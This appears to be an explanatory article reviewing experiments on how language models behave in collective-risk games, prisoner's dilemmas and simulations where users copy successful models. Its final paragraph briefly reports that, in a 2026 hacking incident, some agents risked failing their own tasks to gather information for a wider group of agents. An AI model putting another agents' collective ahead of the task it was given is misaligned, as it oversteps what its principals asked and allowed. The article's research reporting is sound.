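Four of the five models paid about as much at zero risk as at other risk levels. GPT-5.6 Luna paid nothing at zero risk, but it didn't distinguish a small risk from a large one. People did in the 2008 experiment, which had the same rules. Half the groups met the target when the risk was 90 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

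Qwen's players contributed about 18 units each on average, close to a fair share, but their groups almost always failed. They paid 2 units a round for nine rounds, then nearly all paid nothing in the tenth. Every group would have met the target if its players had repeated their ninth-round move. Defecting in a known last round is the selfish choice in a prisoner's dilemma, but here it often isn't. At p = 0.9, a player with 22 units left who expects the others to pay can spend 2 and keep 20 for certain. If the group needs that payment and the player refuses, the player has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 22, worth 2.2 on average. Qwen skipped the last payment equally often whether or not the group needed it, so it seems to have been responding to the round number.

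Grok made the opposite mistake. Its groups typically met the target by the seventh round, but each player then contributed about 13 more units. A benchmark that measured only how often groups met the target would rank Grok and Gemini equally, although Gemini's players kept four times as much.

### Was the prompt asking for it?

The prompt may have encouraged some of this. It called the pool a "climate account", said the group "must" reach the target and hinted twice at an equal split, but it never told the players what to aim for. A model could reasonably have read the target as an instruction.

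Huynh and colleagues tested these features separately. Removing the hints didn't significantly lower any model's payments, and it raised Qwen's from about 18 units to 35. Replacing the moral and dramatic language with neutral wording made little difference at zero risk, where 245 of 300 players paid something, compared with 240 before.

Adding a goal to the neutral wording had a much larger effect. The new opening told each player that it was in a paid economics experiment and that only its own final cash mattered. These are the average payments:

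| Model | p = 0, no goal | p = 0, selfish goal | p = 0.1, selfish goal | p = 0.9, selfish goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Claude and Gemini almost stopped paying at zero risk once they had a selfish goal, so they could evidently recognise that paying there was pointless. Their earlier payments look like a default for a prompt that set no goal. But they still paid a full share at a risk of 10 per cent, even though paying nothing would have left them with 36 units on average instead of 20. Extreme caution could produce this pattern. Only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a low payment at low risk to a fair share at high risk, in line with the calculation.

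The study used only one wording of the goal and did not include an instruction to maximise the group's payoff. It therefore can't show whether the models responded to having a clear goal of any kind or to having a selfish one.

### Right answers that did not change the play

Huynh and colleagues tested whether the payments were flat because the models couldn't work out which choice earned more. They asked one player in each group to compare two plans: pay 2 units every round and meet the target, or pay nothing and miss it. They asked in separate calls so that the answers could not affect the game. Claude answered correctly every time, Gemini 99 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Luna 84 per cent. In the first half of the game, when the risk was 10 per cent, the three models answered that paying nothing was better 97 per cent of the time. Yet the same players paid an average of 20.1 units at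 that risk and 20.3 at a risk of 90 per cent.

Qwen and Grok did worse, with 33 and 46 per cent correct. Qwen answered that paying nothing was better all 90 times, including at a risk of 90 per cent, where that answer is clearly wrong.

The gap between the models' answers and their play is real, but it may not reflect a fixed habit. The question was which plan gave more money on average, and a cautious player could answer it correctly and still pay. The question also included both outcomes, whereas a player in the game has to guess what its partners will do. In the game, the models were told to output only a decision, but they could work through the question first as long as nothing followed the answer. Some models may therefore have calculated when answering the question but not when playing. The payments at zero risk are better evidence of a default because they don't depend on these differences.

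### Five scripted partners

A model might respond to its partners even if it doesn't respond to the risk. To test this, Huynh and colleagues placed each model with five scripted partners, who always paid 0, always paid 2, always paid 4 or copied the group's average. The researchers found the best response by checking all 59,049 possible sequences of the model's ten moves.

The model's best response is to pay nothing if its partners always pay 0, because the group can't meet the target, or if they always pay 4, because the group meets it without the model's help. With the other two kinds of partner, the best response is to pay nothing when p is below 1/2 and 20 units when p is above 1/2.

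No model paid nothing in any of the 1,000 games. The models played optimally in 186 games, and in every one of those the optimum was the 20-unit share. This is a harsh standard, because a model that doesn't know its partners are scripted may sensibly pay early to encourage them. Payments after the outcome was settled are harder to excuse:

| Model | Total paid, partners pay 0 | Of which after failure was certain | Total paid, partners pay 4 | Of which after success was certain |
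|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 0.0 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 0.2 | 10.9 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 0.1 | 15.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 12.1 | 20.4 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 11.1 | 32.9 | 16.2 |

Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna almost always stopped paying when further payments were useless, but Qwen and Grok did not. Some of their wasted payments could be due to poor arithmetic, because the prompt listed past payments without adding them up.

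"Fixed habit" is too strong a description for most of the models. In games with partners who paid a fixed amount, the type of partner explained between 69 and 92 per cent of the variation in payments for every model except Grok. Risk explained at most 5 per cent, even counting its interaction with the type of partner, whereas it would explain half for a player that always made the best response. These models adjusted to what they could see other players doing, but hardly at all to the stated probability of loss. Grok's payments depended mainly on its own first move, which it tended to repeat.

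### Higher stakes in the prisoner's dilemma

Han and colleagues, a larger team that includes all seven researchers from the collective-risk study, changed the stakes in a different way. In their ten-round prisoner's dilemma, players tried to keep their penalties low. Each player received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received no penalty and the other player received 10. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by 0.1, 1 or 10. This doesn't change the best response, so a player that aims only to minimize its average penalty has no reason to play differently.

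GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large nevertheless cooperated more at the two higher stakes levels than at the lowest, though Mistral changed little. Claude's cooperation rate rose by about 25 percentage points. The share of GPT-4o's games that the researchers' classifier labelled "always defect" fell from about 49 per cent at the lowest stakes to 21 per cent at the highest. Three smaller open-weight models also cooperated more as the stakes rose.

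An evolutionary model with the same payoffs predicted the reverse. In it, 100 players copy one another, and a player copies another whose payoff is higher by Δ with probability

1/(1 + e^(−0.1Δ)).

At the ordinary stakes, if one player's average penalty is 4 points lower, others copy that player with probability 0.60. The probability falls to 0.51, little better than chance, when penalties are a tenth as large, and rises to 0.98 when they are ten times as large. Higher stakes therefore make selection stronger, and selection favours constant defection in a game of only ten rounds.

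The disagreement is less serious than it sounds, because the evolutionary model predicts which strategies will spread through a population, not what a single player should do when the numbers grow. It is more surprising that the models reacted to the scale at all. Han and colleagues attribute this to alignment training and to human patterns of reasoning in the training text, but they didn't test either explanation.

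Stakes accounted for only about 2.5 per cent of the variation in the strategy labels. Within games, GPT-4o defected more as the rounds passed, especially at higher stakes, and Mistral tended to defect more when the penalties were largest. The lowest stakes turned whole numbers into decimals such as 0.2 and 0.6, so the models may have reacted partly to how the numbers looked. Every player also had a persona prompt that made it either cooperative or selfish, so these rates don't describe how the models behave without such a prompt.

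In the collective-risk game, the models hardly reacted when p rose from 0.1 to 0.9, although that change reverses which choice has the higher average payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, two of the three main models reacted strongly to multiplied penalties, even though the same choice still has the higher payoff. The two studies tested models from different generations, but neither result is what one would expect from players that compare average payoffs.

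### Do models recognise the games?

Another explanation is that models recognise famous games from their training text and repeat what people usually say or do in them. A model could then defect in the prisoner's dilemma, or pay its share in a climate game, without using the payoffs it was given.

The neutral wording in the collective-risk study removed the name of the game, the climate account and the disaster. With this wording, average payments at risks of 10 and 90 per cent changed by half a unit or less for every model except Grok, so the name did not trigger the equal split. But the rules were still those of the 2008 experiment, and a model could have recognised the game from them.

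Payments at zero risk fit the recognition account fairly well. Discussions of the game usually treat contributing as the way to avert a disaster, and a model repeating that lesson would contribute even when there was no disaster to avert. But a model that divides any target by the number of players and pays its share would also contribute, whether or not it had read about the game. The drop in payments under the selfish goal is ambiguous too, because the opening that set that goal also mentioned an economics experiment, which may have led the model to draw on different training text.

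Several earlier results in the prisoner's dilemma are equally hard to interpret. Most models defected when Cobben and colleagues replaced realistic stories with payoffs alone, and recent models defected in one-shot games but cooperated in repeated ones. Models could produce both patterns either by following textbook advice or by correctly calculating which move pays more.

Recognizing a famous game can't fully explain how models play. Models changed their play as the penalties in a prisoner's dilemma grew, but a model that only recalled the standard answer should have played the same way at every scale. De Melo and colleagues' harmony game is stronger evidence. It looks like a prisoner's dilemma but rewards cooperation, and recent models almost always cooperated, so they must have taken some account of the payoffs. A sharper test would keep a well-known story and as many of its usual numbers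 as possible, but change one payoff so that the familiar answer is wrong.

### Which habits spread when users copy success?

If users switch to the models that earn most, a model's habit matters for its effect on other players as well as on the model itself. Huynh and colleagues had every pair of models play together in different proportions and used the results to simulate this switching.

Everyone in a collective-risk group faces the same outcome, so unless the loss is certain, a player who pays less always does better on average than a partner who pays more, even if the low payment causes the group to fail. Five Gemini players and one Qwen player met the target in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually skipped the last payment. Gemini's habit of paying exactly its share was the most efficient, but it left no surplus to cover the missed payment. Five Claude players and one Qwen player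 met the target every time, because Claude tends to pay slightly too much.

At a risk of 90 per cent, the Qwen player in a group with five Gemini players averaged 9.5 units and each Gemini player 9.2. Six Gemini players together would have averaged 20. What happens next depends on the size of the population:

- In a population of six, everyone plays in the same group. Qwen is slightly ahead of every player it can be compared with, so copying favours it.
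- In a population of 30, a given Gemini player shares a group with the single Qwen player only 5 times in 29. Gemini players therefore average about 18.1 units, well ahead of Qwen's 9.5.

The full simulation, which covers every mixture of the models, gives the same result. In a population of six, copying favoured Qwen at all three risk levels tested. At a risk of 90 per cent, groups met the target 47 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent if users picked a model at random. In a population of 30, Gemini took over almost completely at risks of 50 and 90 per cent, though Qwen still came first at 10 per cent. The lead changed at a population of only seven or eight agents. The winners also changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the candidate models.

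Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, varied group size instead. In their simulation, each of 512 users picks Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini and tells it to be collective or selfish. The models write their strategies as code before the games, rather than choosing moves during play. After each set of games, users compare results with a random peer and tend to copy the peer's model and attitude if the peer earned more.

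The three games were a public goods game, a risk game in which at least half the group must cooperate in each round, and a game with a shared resource that regrows if players limit their harvest. In the table, welfare runs from 0 for the worst possible total to 100 for the best. The figures are averages from the end of 2,000 generations.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
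|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65 | 11% | 4 |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57 | 9% | 23 |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91 | 19% | 15 |

Selfish instructions dominated all three games in groups of 64. Part of the reason is that givers get less back in larger groups. The public pot is doubled and split equally, so each unit given returns half a unit to the giver in a group of four but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Cooperators are also more likely to end up in a fully cooperative group by chance when groups are small. If half the users are collective, a collective user in a group of four has a one-in-eight chance that all three partners are too, and such a group can outearn the others. A group of 64 is almost never all collective.

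The two studies are compatible, although one finds that larger numbers help cooperation and the other that they hurt it. Copying favours selfish play when earnings differ mostly within groups, as they do when the population is a single group or is made up of large, similar groups. Cooperative play has a better chance when some groups as a whole do visibly better than others. Rules also matter, since selection raised welfare in *CoopEval* under repetition, mediation and contracts. Willis and colleagues suggest adding reputation systems, communication or limits on what agents may do where many agents interact.

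### From games to deployed agents

Shared-resource problems already arise outside experiments. Willis and colleagues describe how crawlers collecting training data for language models sent so many requests to small code-hosting sites that some went offline. This does not show that a model's score in a game predicts how it would act in such a situation, because the crawlers' operators, rather than a model, may have set the request rate.

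There is good reason to doubt that scores from these games carry over directly to real jobs. Several models ranked in nearly the opposite order in Affonso's repeated games and Cobben and colleagues' one-shot stories, even though those two tests are far more alike than a game and a job. Deployed agents also usually have a stated goal. One paragraph about personal earnings removed nearly all of Claude's and Gemini's payments at zero risk, so a score from a prompt with no goal may not predict well how an assistant behaves when its owner has told it to save money. Willis and colleagues present their results as a guide to risks, not as forecasts, because their agents could not communicate or revise their strategies during play.

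Some research does point to a link. Huynh and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens on 35 open models. According to its title, cooperative profiles predict how well teams of models perform in scientific workflows. Outside games, some OpenAI agents in a July 2026 hacking incident risked failing their own tasks to gain information for a larger group of agents, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).
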